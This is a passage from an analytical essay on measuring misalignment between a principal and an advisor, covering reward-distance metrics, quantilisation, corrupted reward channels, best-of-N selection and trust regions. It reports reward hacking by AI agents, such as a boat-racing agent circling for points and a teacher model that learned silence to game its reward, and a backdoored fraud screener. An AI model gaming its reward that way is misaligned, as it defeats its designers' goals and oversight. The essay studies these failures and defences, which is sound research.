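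Recent theory suggests that a better distance could not remove this dependence on coverage. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) considers agents that learn a reward function from data. Without an extra assumption, every learning method has some true reward for which its regret is at least of order √(*C*ε), where ε is the average squared error of the best available reward model and *C* grows as the data cover relevant behaviour less well. Here, as with EPIC, poor coverage multiplies the harm from a given average error, though the result doesn't prove that EPIC needs *K* in particular.

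Poor coverage also makes EPIC hard to compute. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that a hundred-square grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square will make fewer than 400 of them. The averages in EPIC's first step then rely on rewards nobody has observed. Their alternative adds further averages suited to the transitions in the sample. In their experiments, ranging from simple grids to the video game StarCraft II, it was better than EPIC at recognising when two reward functions came from the same agent.

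According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), distances like these are most useful for evaluating a reward model on existing data when the true rewards are available for comparison. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains a reward model to reduce the EPIC distance. Mirage is a warning about training this way, because a model can closely match its target on the training data and still reward disastrous behaviour elsewhere.

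### STARC, for a known environment

Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances, the STARC metrics (Standardised Reward Comparison), that use information about how the environment works. Each takes three steps:

1. Apply a linear rule that gives two reward functions the same result exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide the result by its size, so that positive scaling doesn't matter.
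3. Measure the distance between the two standardised results.

For the first step, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, represent each reward function by the shortest vector among its equivalents. They then scale each vector to unit length and take half the Euclidean distance between the two, which equals sin(θ/2) for the projected angle θ. Another version replaces each reward with the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than following some fixed policy, and is easier to estimate in large environments.

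Skalse and colleagues prove three things about every STARC metric *d*. Write *J*₁(π) for the principal's expected reward from policy π and *J*₂(π) for the advisor's. For a given environment with finitely many states and actions, there is a constant *U* such that, whenever the advisor likes π₂ at least as much as π₁,

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2) \le U\cdot\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right)\cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

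There is also a positive constant *L* such that, for some pair of policies that the advisor ranks in this way, the principal's loss is at least *L* times the same range times *d*. The worst-case regret is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. The third result, uniqueness, is that if two distances both satisfy the upper and lower bounds, each is at most a constant multiple of the other, because both bound the same worst-case regret.

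Despite the lower bound, an advisor at a positive distance may do no harm. On the square, an advisor turned 10° anticlockwise still picks the principal's best corner. But if he has to choose between (1, −1) and (−0.678, 1), he is indifferent, and if he picks the second she loses 0.453, or 17% of her range. The worst case covers every pair of options he might have to choose between, so it is most relevant when he might face a restricted menu or settle for a modest improvement.

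*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) computes this kind of worst case directly, using linear programming to find the worst pair of options when one set of linear weights is used in place of another and attributes lie between 0 and 1. For the two arrows just described, the calculation again gives 17%. When the objectives are weighted sums and the possible options are known, a principal can therefore calculate the worst-case regret instead of bounding it with a distance.

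Uniqueness up to a constant also guarantees little when the constants are large. With Skalse and Abate's version, the bound derived earlier implies that *U* can be twice the diameter of the option set divided by its smallest width, which is 2.8 for the square and 200 for the long rectangle. In the rectangle, the 1° turn that loses the principal 64% of her range is a distance of only 0.009.

### What EPIC misses

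EPIC removes potential shaping but not redistribution, and Skalse and colleagues use this to prove that the EPIC distance gives no upper bound on regret like the one STARC gives. When one reward function is the negative of the other, the regret is 100% of the principal's range. Multiplying both by a tiny positive number changes no preferences, and neither does adding the same large redistribution term to both, such as a big reward for a move that never happens in the environment. The regret is therefore still 100%, but the shared term now dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance can be as close to zero as we like.

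This is consistent with the guarantee from Gleave and colleagues, which measures regret relative to the overall size of the reward function. In the counterexample, the overall size stays large while the amount at stake shrinks, so the loss is tiny in absolute terms even though the principal loses everything she could have gained.

EPIC distance gives no lower bound on regret either. Suppose two reward functions give reward only for one action in one state, in slightly different amounts depending on the next state. In any environment, both rank policies by how often they take that action, yet the EPIC distance between them is positive. Gleave and colleagues had already observed that no distance can give a lower bound for every environment at once. If each next state is random regardless of the action, all policies have the same return, and even opposite objectives cause no regret.

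I think the choice between STARC and EPIC depends mainly on whether the principal knows which environment the advisor will act in. If she does, she should use STARC, which ignores rewards for moves that are impossible there. If the advisor may end up in a new environment, she should use EPIC, which counts those moves, because they may become possible.

DARD, a distance that Wulfe and colleagues proposed in 2022, has the same form as EPIC but draws next states from the environment's actual dynamics. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards assigned to impossible moves can still affect it. In their example, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does, and two reward functions differ only on moves that never happen. No policy does better than any other, but the DARD distance between the two reward functions is positive.

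In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC metric based on advantages. Changing how that STARC metric measures length raised its correlation to 0.873, even though this choice affects only the constants in the uniqueness theorem.

These distances are harder to estimate accurately in larger environments. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and a reshaped version of it as 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, an angle of 53°, when the correct distance was 0. For the exact opposite of the true reward, the estimate was 1.71 instead of 2, or about 117°. The estimates ranked the reward functions correctly but were too inaccurate to use safely in a regret bound. Nyanhongo and colleagues add that estimating advantages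 can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, which these distances were supposed to avoid.

Skalse and Abate use their version to study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's objective from its behaviour. They find that very mild errors in the assumed link between objectives and behaviour can put the inferred reward far from the true one.

### Stopping before the corner

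An agent in training usually improves its policy gradually, and the principal can stop it before it reaches a corner. Karwowski and colleagues studied this process in grids, trees and random environments that they generated. For each environment, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then mixed the two in varying proportions to get proxies at different angles from the true reward. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength.

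Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The figure depends on the choice of environments and rewards, so it is not an estimate for real systems, but it shows that such drops can occur without a specially designed proxy.

The square shows why they happen. Suppose the principal's arrow points at 30°, the advisor's points at 95°, and the advisor starts at the centre. He first moves straight along his own arrow, which raises her payoff from 0 to 0.424. At the top edge, he can gain more only by moving left to the corner (−1, 1), and her payoff falls to −0.366. If his arrow pointed at 85°, he would move right instead, and her payoff would rise to 1.366. Karwowski and colleagues found the same pattern in an environment with two states and two actions, where the final policy switched abruptly to a different corner once the angle passed a critical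 value.

As long as the angle is below 90°, the first stretch from the interior always helps the principal, and the danger begins at the boundary. Suppose she knows that the angle is at most θ. A move that makes an angle φ with the proxy could make an angle of up to φ + θ with her true objective, so it might harm her if φ + θ is more than 90°. Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a test. A move from policy A to policy B is certain not to reduce the true reward exactly when

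$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(B)-J_{\text{proxy}}(A)}{\|\eta^B-\eta^A\|} \ge \sin\theta\,\|R_{\text{proxy}}\|,$$

where the reward vector is the projected one. The gain per unit of distance shrinks along the path of steepest ascent, so the agent should stop at the first move that fails the test.

On the square, with the advisor turned anticlockwise and the angle known, this rule removes the jump at 60°. The advisor goes to the best corner until 30°. Beyond that he stops at the top edge, and the principal gets 1 just past 30°, 0.5 at 60° and 0 at 90°. Her reward still jumps at 30°, from 1.366 to 1, but this is much smaller than the jump at 60° was. The drawback is that she gets only 0.576 from an advisor turned 55°, who would have gone on to her best corner if she hadn't stopped him.

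Karwowski and colleagues also bound how much true reward the agent can miss by stopping. If both reward vectors have length 1 and the agent stops after a straight stretch of length *m*, it has gained *m* cos θ in true reward. It could have gained at most *D* in total, so it ends up at most *D* − *m* cos θ below the best policy.

In their experiments the rule prevented every drop, but it lost between about 10% of the true reward, on average, in random environments and 44% in one where the agent had to avoid a cliff. The median loss in the random environments was only about 0.1%, so a minority of cases accounted for most of the average loss. The rule also fails to protect the principal if the true angle is larger than she assumed.

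If a principal can choose any policy, not just a stopping point on one path, she can maximise her worst case over all rewards within the angle θ of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues show that she should reward movement along the proxy's direction and subtract tan θ times the movement perpendicular to it. Liu and colleagues derived a formula of the same form for correlated proxies, with the correlation *r* in place of cos θ.

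## The share of states in which the advisor is adversarial

An advisor can share the principal's objective in most situations and oppose it in a few. A company's lawyer might want the company to win every case except those against his former employer, which he wants it to lose. When the advisor's utility is the negative of the principal's in some states and identical to it in all others, we can measure the divergence by *q*, the share of states in which the two are opposed. The share is 0 for a fully aligned advisor and 1 for a fully adversarial one.

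Suppose that chance picks the state, and that in every state one action pays the principal 1 and the other pays −1. Under full delegation, the advisor picks the good action in a share 1 − *q* of states and the bad one in the rest, so the principal's expected payoff is

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot(-1) = 1-2q.$$

If the actions yield *A* and −*A* instead, the payoff is (1 − 2*q*)*A*. It falls linearly, by 2% of the aligned payoff for each extra percentage point of adversarial states.

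With cheap talk, the line has a kink at *q* = ½. Suppose each of the two actions is equally likely to be the good one. When *q* is below ½, the principal does best to follow the recommendation, and the advisor has no reason to lie because he gets the action he wants. When *q* is above ½, following the recommendation would lead her to the wrong action more often than the right one. She can't gain by doing the opposite, because he would then recommend the opposite of what he wants. She therefore ignores him and gets 0.

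### When some states matter more than others

Suppose there are 100 equally likely states with two actions each. In 99 of them the actions are worth 1 and −1 to the principal, and in the last they are worth 1,000 and −1,000. With an aligned advisor, she gets (99 + 1,000)/100 = 10.99 on average. An advisor who is adversarial only in the last state has *q* = 1%, but with him she averages (99 − 1,000)/100 = −9.01. An advisor who is adversarial only in one of the other states also has *q* = 1%, and with him she averages 10.97.

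We can restore the straight line by weighting each state by its stakes, the difference between its best and worst payoffs. The last state has 1,000/1,099 of the total stakes, or about 91%. Replacing *q* with 0.91 gives (1 − 1.82) × 10.99, or about −9.01.

The correlation between the two utilities over all 200 pairs of states and actions is about −0.9998, which makes the advisor look almost completely adversarial even though he gives good advice in 99 states. Correlation multiplies the principal's utility by the advisor's, so it weights each state by the square of its stakes. This raises the last state's weight from 91% to 99.99%. If the utilities in the last state were 9.95 and −9.95 instead, the correlation would be zero, but the principal would still get 82% of the aligned payoff.

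Weighting by stakes gives the right payoff under full delegation, but the principal has to know the stakes. She can also easily misjudge the weighted share from a random test. If she checks 50 of the 100 states at random, she has an even chance of missing the last state and concluding that the share is zero. If she draws states with probability proportional to their stakes, each draw has a 91% chance of finding it.

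Companies that deploy language models face a similar problem, because they test a model on perhaps a thousand queries before it answers billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk from untested queries. They measure each test query's probability of producing a harmful answer, even if the query hasn't produced one, and extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

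### When chance doesn't pick the state

That assumption fails if someone chooses the state because the advisor is adversarial there. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) imagine a tax authority that buys a program to screen returns for fraud. The program is 90% accurate on ordinary returns, but its developer has built in a secret flaw. A small change to a return, such as a particular way of writing the address, makes the program approve it, and the developer sells such changes to tax evaders. The altered returns may be a tiny share of all possible returns but most of the fraudulent ones the authority receives.

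In the example with payoffs of 1 and −1, a hostile person who can pick any state lowers the payoff from 1 to −1 if even one state is adversarial, so the payoff curve has a jump at *q* = 0.

Searching through a limited number of states gives a curve between the straight line and the jump. Suppose an agent draws *N* states at random and goes to an adversarial one if it finds any. The principal's payoff is then

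$$2(1-q)^N - 1.$$

At *q* = 1%, this is 0.98 for one draw, 0.81 for ten and −0.27 for a hundred. The slope at *q* = 0 is −2*N*, so the curve falls more steeply there as the number of draws grows. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in AI models that turn images and instructions into actions. As the number of candidate actions grew, picking the one with the highest predicted score increasingly favoured candidates whose scores were too high.

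### Why an optimiser finds the corrupt states

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model an agent that sees a reward between 0 and 1 in each state. In a corrupt state, this observed reward differs from the true reward, which is what the designer cares about. An AI agent can often choose which states to visit. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a boat-racing game got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

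A state can be corrupt without being adversarial. A state that shows a reward of *r* as 1 − *r* reverses the designer's preferences, but one whose sensor is stuck at 1 is also corrupt. Errors matter most when they make a state look better than it is, because an agent that maximises observed reward seeks out states with overstated rewards and avoids those with understated ones. It may therefore spend all its time in corrupt states even if they are very rare.

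Everitt and colleagues first show that no agent can do well if any kind of corruption is possible. Every environment then has a counterpart in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* but the agent sees exactly the same thing. The agent behaves the same way in both, so it loses in one whatever it gains in the other. They prove that its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

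They therefore make the problem easier with four assumptions:

- At most *k* of the *n* states are corrupt.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- It can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of states have a true reward below δ. At least half the states are therefore worth ½ or more, and at least a tenth are worth 0.9 or more.

Even so, two corrupt states are enough to give an optimiser an average regret of 1 − 1/*n* per step. Suppose the observed rewards of the *n* states are evenly spaced from 1/*n* to 1. The optimiser settles in the state with an observed reward of 1. If that state's true reward is 1/*n*, and the state with an observed reward of 1/*n* has a true reward of 1, the optimiser loses 1 − 1/*n* at every step. With 200 states, corrupting just these two, or 1% of the total, produces a regret of 0.995 out of a maximum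 of 1.

Telling the agent that its reward may be corrupt doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. After exploring, this agent will usually still prefer one state, but that state is corrupt and nearly worthless in some other environment that the agent can't distinguish from its own.

### Choosing at random among good-looking states

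Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a partial remedy called quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random from its best options instead of always taking the best one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the danger of full optimisation with an AI that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Let *q* = *k*/*n* be the share of corrupt states. At least (1 − δ)*n* states are truly worth δ or more, so the chance of picking a corrupt state worth less than that is at most *q*/(1 − δ). The agent's expected true reward is therefore at least

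$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{1-\delta}\right).$$

A higher δ means better states but fewer of them, which makes the corrupt ones harder to avoid. The best choice is δ = 1 − √*q*, and it gives the bound

$$\text{average regret} \le 1-\left(1-\sqrt q\right)^2.$$

At *q* = 1%, the agent picks from states that show a reward of at least 0.9, and its regret is at most 0.19. About half of this bound comes from accepting a reward of 0.9, and the rest from a 10% chance of picking a worthless state.

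The following table gives the worst-case loss when two states are corrupt. In the third column, the state is drawn at random and the advisor picks between two actions worth 1 and 0. In the last two columns, the agent picks the state.

| Number of states | Corrupt share *q* | Chance picks the state | Optimiser | Bound for the quantiliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.9995 | 0.06 |
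| 200 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 4% | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.75 |

Quantilisation removes the jump at zero, but the bound is still very steep there. Because of the square root, the principal has to make corrupt states a hundred times rarer to cut the bound to about a tenth.

The bound also depends on the assumption that good states are plentiful. If we rescale the payoffs in the 100-state example to run from 0 to 1, all but one of the 200 possible outcomes are worth about ½ or less, so the assumption fails. Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation on a grid of 25 tiles, with one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. Most of the others were worth 0.1. The theorem would have guaranteed an average of 0.64 if its assumptions had held. The quantiliser with the recommended δ averaged 0.77 when there were four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, but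 0.05 when there was only one. A standard learning agent never averaged more than about 0.03.

Randomness helps only if the agent chooses randomly among states rather than actions. Suppose one action leads to a good state and ninety-nine lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. An agent that picks actions at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, whereas a quantiliser picks at random between the two states and reaches the good one half the time. If corruption were unrelated to how good a state looked, picking at random would have no advantage over picking the state that looked best.

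In many environments the agent can't earn much by staying in one state. Everitt and colleagues extend the method to agents that collect rewards from several states, but they describe the extension as unsuitable for practical use. Its guarantee can also become very weak because the agent spends much of its time travelling between states. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* later gave an efficient algorithm for a related version, in which an unknown penalty replaces the corrupt reward. The penalty can be large in some states, but its average must be limited when the agent follows a reference distribution, such as the choices people would make.

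### Later limits on the guarantee

Best-of-*N* selection generates *N* answers from a language model and returns the one with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare it with every other way of using the same scores. Let ε² be the mean squared error of the scores over the model's ordinary answers, and let *C* measure how far a good way of answering departs from what the model usually does. For any *C* from 16 up to the largest value possible, every method has a regret of at least

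$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$$

on some problem. If scores are wrong by 1 for 1% of answers and right for the rest, ε² is 0.01, and this limit is 0.1 at *C* = 16. The hardest problems may have errors of a different kind, so the result doesn't prove that the quantiliser's bound is the best possible. But it rules out any general method whose regret shrinks in proportion to the mean squared error.

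Best-of-*N* falls short of this limit. Its regret can grow with √*N*, and even with the best *N* it can be of order ε^(2/3), which is much larger than ε when errors are small. Huang and colleagues match the limit, up to a constant factor, by sampling answers with the same kind of χ² penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues used in training. On a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-*N* rose and then fell as *N* grew, while their method's accuracy did not fall. Getting the best guarantee requires knowing *C* and ε.

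True reward may also fall at first and then rise as selection gets stronger, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

The choice of penalty matters because some penalties barely restrict rare events. Developers often use the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes each action than the old one did. Suppose a policy raises the probability of a disastrous action from one in a million to one in a hundred. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, but χ² is about 100. A quantiliser that picks from the top 10% of the old policy's actions could raise that probability to at most one in 100,000. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the errors in the scores are heavy-tailed, a policy under a KL penalty can score arbitrarily high and still be no more useful than the original model.

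### If the principal can recognise the adversarial states

A principal who can tell when the advisor is adversarial can delegate in all other states. Suppose she has no other information in the adversarial states and picks an action at random there. With equal stakes, her payoff rises from 1 − 2*q* to 1 − *q*. In the 100-state example, it rises from −9.01 to 0.99. The warning sign is useful even if it gives many false alarms. If it also went off in 50 harmless states, she would lose 0.5 by ignoring the advisor there, but she would still gain 10 in the last state.

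*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) gives one way to recognise corrupt states, assuming that true reward changes gradually between neighbouring states and that corruption produces sharp spikes. If two neighbouring states show rewards of 11 and 6, and true rewards can differ by at most 1 between neighbours, at least one state must be corrupt. The algorithm marks states as corrupt, starting with those that conflict most with others, until no conflicts remain. If corrupt states always conflict more than sound ones, it finds every corrupt state. The agent then loses nothing in the long run if at least one of the best routes avoids the corrupt states.

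In one test, a standard agent earned a true reward of 48, while an agent using the algorithm earned the maximum of 64. The second agent needed about 1.8 times as many training episodes as an agent that saw only true rewards. It also earned 64 on another map, where the best route had to pass through corrupt states.

An agent doesn't need the assumption of gradual change if it can learn about a state's reward from other states. A robot whose reward sensor fails in the shower could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is good. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*k* different states. In the second case, at most *k* of the observations are wrong, so the majority is right. This doesn't work if the same mistake affects every source, such as a misconception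 shared by everyone who evaluates the agent.

### If she cannot

A principal who can't recognise the adversarial states can still limit the stakes in any one state. In the 100-state example, delegating is better than acting at random as long as the payoff in the last state is less than 99. An investor might therefore cap the size of each trade without knowing which trades her advisor would sabotage.

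The principal can sometimes also make the advisor's errors harmless without finding them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a program that adds and subtracts numbers that wrap around, as on a clock, and gets a random 15% of problems wrong. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *r*, asks the program for *x* + *r* and *y* − *r*, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat the process with new values of *r* and take the most common result.

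The method randomizes the inputs even if an enemy chose *x* and *y*, so the share of bad inputs again determines the risk. It works because addition lets us reconstruct one answer from others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results when the correct answers are close to certain simple functions, including linear functions and shallow decision trees. They assume that nature determines the correct answers and that the enemy controls only the program and the question. They view the results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day protect real AI systems.

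A common safeguard for AI agents that act over a long period is to keep their behaviour close to that of a trusted person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail if the agent has only a learned model of that person. In unfamiliar situations, the model gives some probability to actions the person would never take, and the agent can exploit this uncertainty. In one experiment, a language model played a teacher and was rewarded when a student's replies sounded positive. Empty replies counted as neutral. Although the teacher's KL divergence from an ordinary language model was limited, it learned to stay silent, which led the student to stay silent too. An AI judge preferred the ordinary model's teaching in 89% of comparisons.

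Cohen and colleagues propose keeping several plausible models of the trusted person and giving each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. If one of the models is correct, an action the person would never take has a probability of zero, even in a new situation. The agent asks for help less often as it learns, but nobody yet has a practical way to build the full method. A small set of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the set could leave out the correct model.

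## The probability that the advisor is adversarial

A principal may know that some advisors would serve her faithfully and others would harm her, but not know which kind she has. She can describe the danger with a probability, such as Dworczak and Smolin's α, the chance that the advisor is truthful. Under their guarantee, she plans as though she had a perfect ally with probability α and a complete adversary with probability 1 − α.

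α describes the principal's uncertainty, so a value of 0.7 doesn't mean the advisor's objective is 30% of the way to the adversarial extreme. Two principals with the same advisor can hold different values of α if they have different evidence about him.

Suppose one action is worth 1, the other is worth −1, and the principal fully delegates. If the advisor has a probability *p* of being adversarial in every state, her expected payoff is 1 − 2*p*. It is the same if the advisor is certain to be adversarial in a share *p* of states, but the risks differ. Over 100 decisions, an advisor who is adversarial in 1% of states chooses the worse action about once, so she gets a total of about 98. If there is instead a 1% chance that the advisor is adversarial in every state, she gets 100 with probability 99% and −100 with probability 1%. The average is again 98, but making more decisions with the same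 advisor doesn't spread the risk.

A good record may not show the principal whether her advisor is adversarial. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies agents with uncertain motives who can show that they are reliable only through their actions. Such an agent benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations he then benefits from exploiting that reputation. If an adversary would have behaved just as well so far, the advisor's good behaviour is no evidence about his motives.

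### Why the guarantee never jumps

Fix a decision rule, and write *A* for its expected payoff with a truthful advisor and *W* for its worst-case expected payoff. Its guarantee is

$$\alpha A + (1-\alpha)W = W + \alpha(A-W),$$

which is a straight line in α. The slope *A* − *W* is never negative, because an advisor who may send any message may also send the true one. The slope measures how much the principal has exposed herself to the advisor, and it is zero if she ignores him.

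For each α, the principal picks the rule whose line is highest. The upper edge of a set of lines is convex, so the slope of the guarantee never falls as α increases.

The principal's expected payoff can't jump as α changes, either. Let *D* be the difference between the best and worst payoffs that the decision allows. No line is steeper than *D*, so if α falls by 0.01 and the principal keeps her old rule, she loses at most 0.01*D*. She would change the rule only if that reduced the loss.

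Mixing the principal's utility with its negative produced a jump at a weight of ½ because a single advisor optimised the weighted objective. Here, two advisors each make their choice first, and the weights then average the resulting payoffs.

### Two actions and no private information

Suppose an investor can accept or decline a project. Declining is worth 0. The project will gain 0.4 or lose 0.6 with equal probability. The advisor knows which will happen, while the investor knows only the odds.

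Dworczak and Smolin summarise such a problem with two numbers. *G* is the average gain from accepting, with cases counted as zero if the advisor's information is against accepting. *L* is the average loss from accepting, with cases counted as zero if his information favours accepting. Here *G* = ½ × 0.4 = 0.2 and *L* = ½ × 0.6 = 0.3. Without advice, accepting would be worth *G* − *L* = −0.1, so the investor declines.

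If she follows every recommendation, a truthful advisor earns her 0.2. The worst advisor recommends only the bad project, which costs her 0.3. Her guarantee from trusting him is therefore

$$0.2\alpha - 0.3(1-\alpha) = 0.5\alpha - 0.3,$$

which is positive only when α is above 0.6. The best guarantee is 0 up to α = 0.6 and 0.5α − 0.3 after that, so it has a kink but no jump.

A compromise doesn't help. Suppose she accepts with probability *h* after a favourable recommendation and with a lower probability *l* after an unfavourable one. Her guarantee is

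$$h\,\big(\alpha G-(1-\alpha)L\big) + l\,\big((1-\alpha)G-\alpha L\big).$$

This is linear in *h* and *l*, so some extreme rule is always best: always accept, always decline, or follow the advisor completely. Apart from ties, Dworczak and Smolin prove, she should trust every message when α exceeds

$$\frac{\max(L,G)}{L+G}$$

and ignore them all when α is lower. The threshold is ½ when gains and losses balance, and higher otherwise. For an advisor with α = 0.75, trust pays only if neither *L* nor *G* is more than three times the other. If the stakes are more lopsided than that, the investor already knows fairly well what to do, and the advisor has little to add that would be worth the risk.

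At α = 0.59 the investor declines every project, and at 0.61 she accepts each one the advisor recommends. If she misjudges α slightly and uses the wrong rule, the guarantee falls by only about 0.005, because the possible gain and loss from accepting nearly cancel out on average. The change of rule has a much larger effect on what she gets with each kind of advisor. Just below the threshold she gets 0 with either kind, whereas just above it she gets 0.2 with a truthful advisor and −0.3 with the worst one.

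The cancellation also depends on the untruthful advisor being as harmful as possible. Suppose he would instead recommend every project. The investor would then lose only 0.1 on average by following him, and trust would be worth 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08 at the threshold. If she goes by the guarantee, her actual expected payoff would jump from 0 to 0.08 there. If she had known how he misreports, she would have started trusting him at α = ⅓.

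Screening advisors is worthwhile because the guarantee is convex in α. Suppose a test splits a pool of advisors with α = 0.6 into two equal groups, one with α = 0.9 and one with α = 0.3. The investor's guarantee is 0.15 with the first group and 0 with the second, so it averages 0.075. Without the test, it is 0.

### A decision with room for partial trust

Trust can grow gradually if the principal's best response changes with each small change in her beliefs. In one of Dworczak and Smolin's examples, a doctor must decide whether to order further tests, and she gets 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Half of all patients are sick. The doctor examines the patient and an AI reads an X-ray. Based on either source alone, the probability that the patient is sick is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The doctor is right 75% of the time on her own, and would be right 83.3% of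 the time if she combined her examination with a truthful AI report.

The AI reports a probability, and the doctor trims extreme reports to the nearest end of an interval that Dworczak and Smolin call the trust region. Up to α = ½ the interval contains only the prior probability of 50%, so she ignores the AI. Above ½, its lower end is at

$$\frac{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)(1+2\alpha)}-(1-\alpha)}{2\alpha},$$

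and its upper end is equally far from 100%. The guaranteed accuracies in the table follow from this formula.

| α | Reports taken at face value | Guaranteed accuracy | Guaranteed accuracy if she trusted every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | only 50% | 75.0% | 54.2% |
| 0.6 | 45% to 55% | 75.3% | 60.0% |
| 0.75 | 36% to 64% | 76.7% | 68.8% |
| 0.9 | 24% to 76% | 79.7% | 77.5% |
| 0.95 | 17% to 83% | 81.2% | 80.4% |
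| 1 | 0% to 100% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The doctor would need α to be above 6/7 if she had to trust every report or none. She can benefit from any α above ½ by trimming the extreme reports.

The case α = 0.75 shows where the endpoints come from. The most harmful AI reports a very low probability when it thinks the patient is probably sick, and a very high one when it thinks the patient is probably healthy. About 68% of the reports below 36% are truthful, with true probabilities averaging 18%. The other 32% are lies, with true probabilities averaging 75%. The patients with reports below 36% therefore have an average probability of sickness of 36%, which is the probability the doctor assigns them.

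She therefore has no reason to abandon the rule after hearing a report if she expects the lies to be spread over the low reports in the right proportions. The delegating investor in Ottaviani's model, by contrast, had to commit in advance not to correct the advice.

If the AI reports a 5% probability of sickness, the doctor would normally skip the tests unless her own examination put the probability above 95%. At α = 0.75, she treats the report as 36%, so she orders the tests if her examination puts the probability above 64%. For any α below 1, the AI's report alone can never determine whether she orders them.

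The guarantee in this example has no kink at ½, because its slope is the doctor's exposure to the AI, which starts at zero and grows with the trust region. In the investment example, exposure jumped from 0 to 0.5. The two curves have the same horizontal axis, so the difference between them comes from the decision problem.

The decision also affects which reports the doctor should trust. If correctly testing a sick patient is worth more than correctly sparing a healthy one, the whole region of trusted reports moves upward, so she becomes more willing to believe high probabilities and more sceptical of low ones.

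With more than two states, each report is a list of probabilities, and the trust region is a connected set of such lists. Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to a trust-region rule. When the advisor reports a belief outside the region, the principal acts on the "nearest" belief inside it, meaning the one whose best response would do best if the report were true. Two beliefs that differ a lot therefore count as close if their best responses are similar.

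Extreme reports can be trimmed even when the advisor isn't worst-case. Alonso and Padró i Miquel (2025), in *Competitive capture of public opinion*, study two opposed parties that compete to distort the news, and find that their efforts undermine learning instead of cancelling out. Dworczak and Smolin observe that in these equilibria, citizens take moderate messages at face value and treat extreme ones as endpoints. When an advisor has a constant bias, however, every message is coarse, including the moderate ones.

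### How little trust can be enough

Advice can be worth following even when the advisor is probably untruthful. Suppose one of ten parts in a machine is faulty, each equally likely, and the owner can replace only one. A mechanic who knows which part is faulty names one, and he is truthful with probability α. If the owner replaces the part he names, she is right with probability at least α, even if an untruthful mechanic never names the faulty part. A guess is right 10% of the time, so following his advice is better than guessing whenever α is above 0.1.

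If the probability α that a mechanic is truthful is below 0.1, an untruthful mechanic can make the advice worthless. A message is uninformative only if it is equally likely whichever part is faulty. When part 3 is faulty, truthful mechanics say "part 3", so that message has probability at least α. To be uninformative, it must also have probability at least α when any of the other nine parts is faulty. The same holds for all ten messages, and their probabilities add up to 1, so an adversary can make them all uninformative only if 10α is at most 1.

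When α is above a certain threshold, the advisor is useful in every decision where any information has some value. Dworczak and Smolin prove that with *N* states this threshold is always between 1/*N* and ½ and can take any value in that range. If the advisor has *K* possible beliefs and none is a weighted combination of the others, the threshold is 1/*K*.

Extra states don't always help. If the advisor's beliefs are spread symmetrically over a ball, an adversary can cancel each truthful report by sending the same report when he holds the opposite belief. The threshold is then ½ for any number of states.

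The principal also needs enough actions to make use of the information. If she has only two actions and no information of her own, the threshold max(*L*, *G*)/(*L* + *G*) is never below ½. If the machine's owner could only replace part 3 or leave the machine alone, she could no longer benefit from an advisor with α = 0.2.

### When the untruthful advisor has a goal of his own

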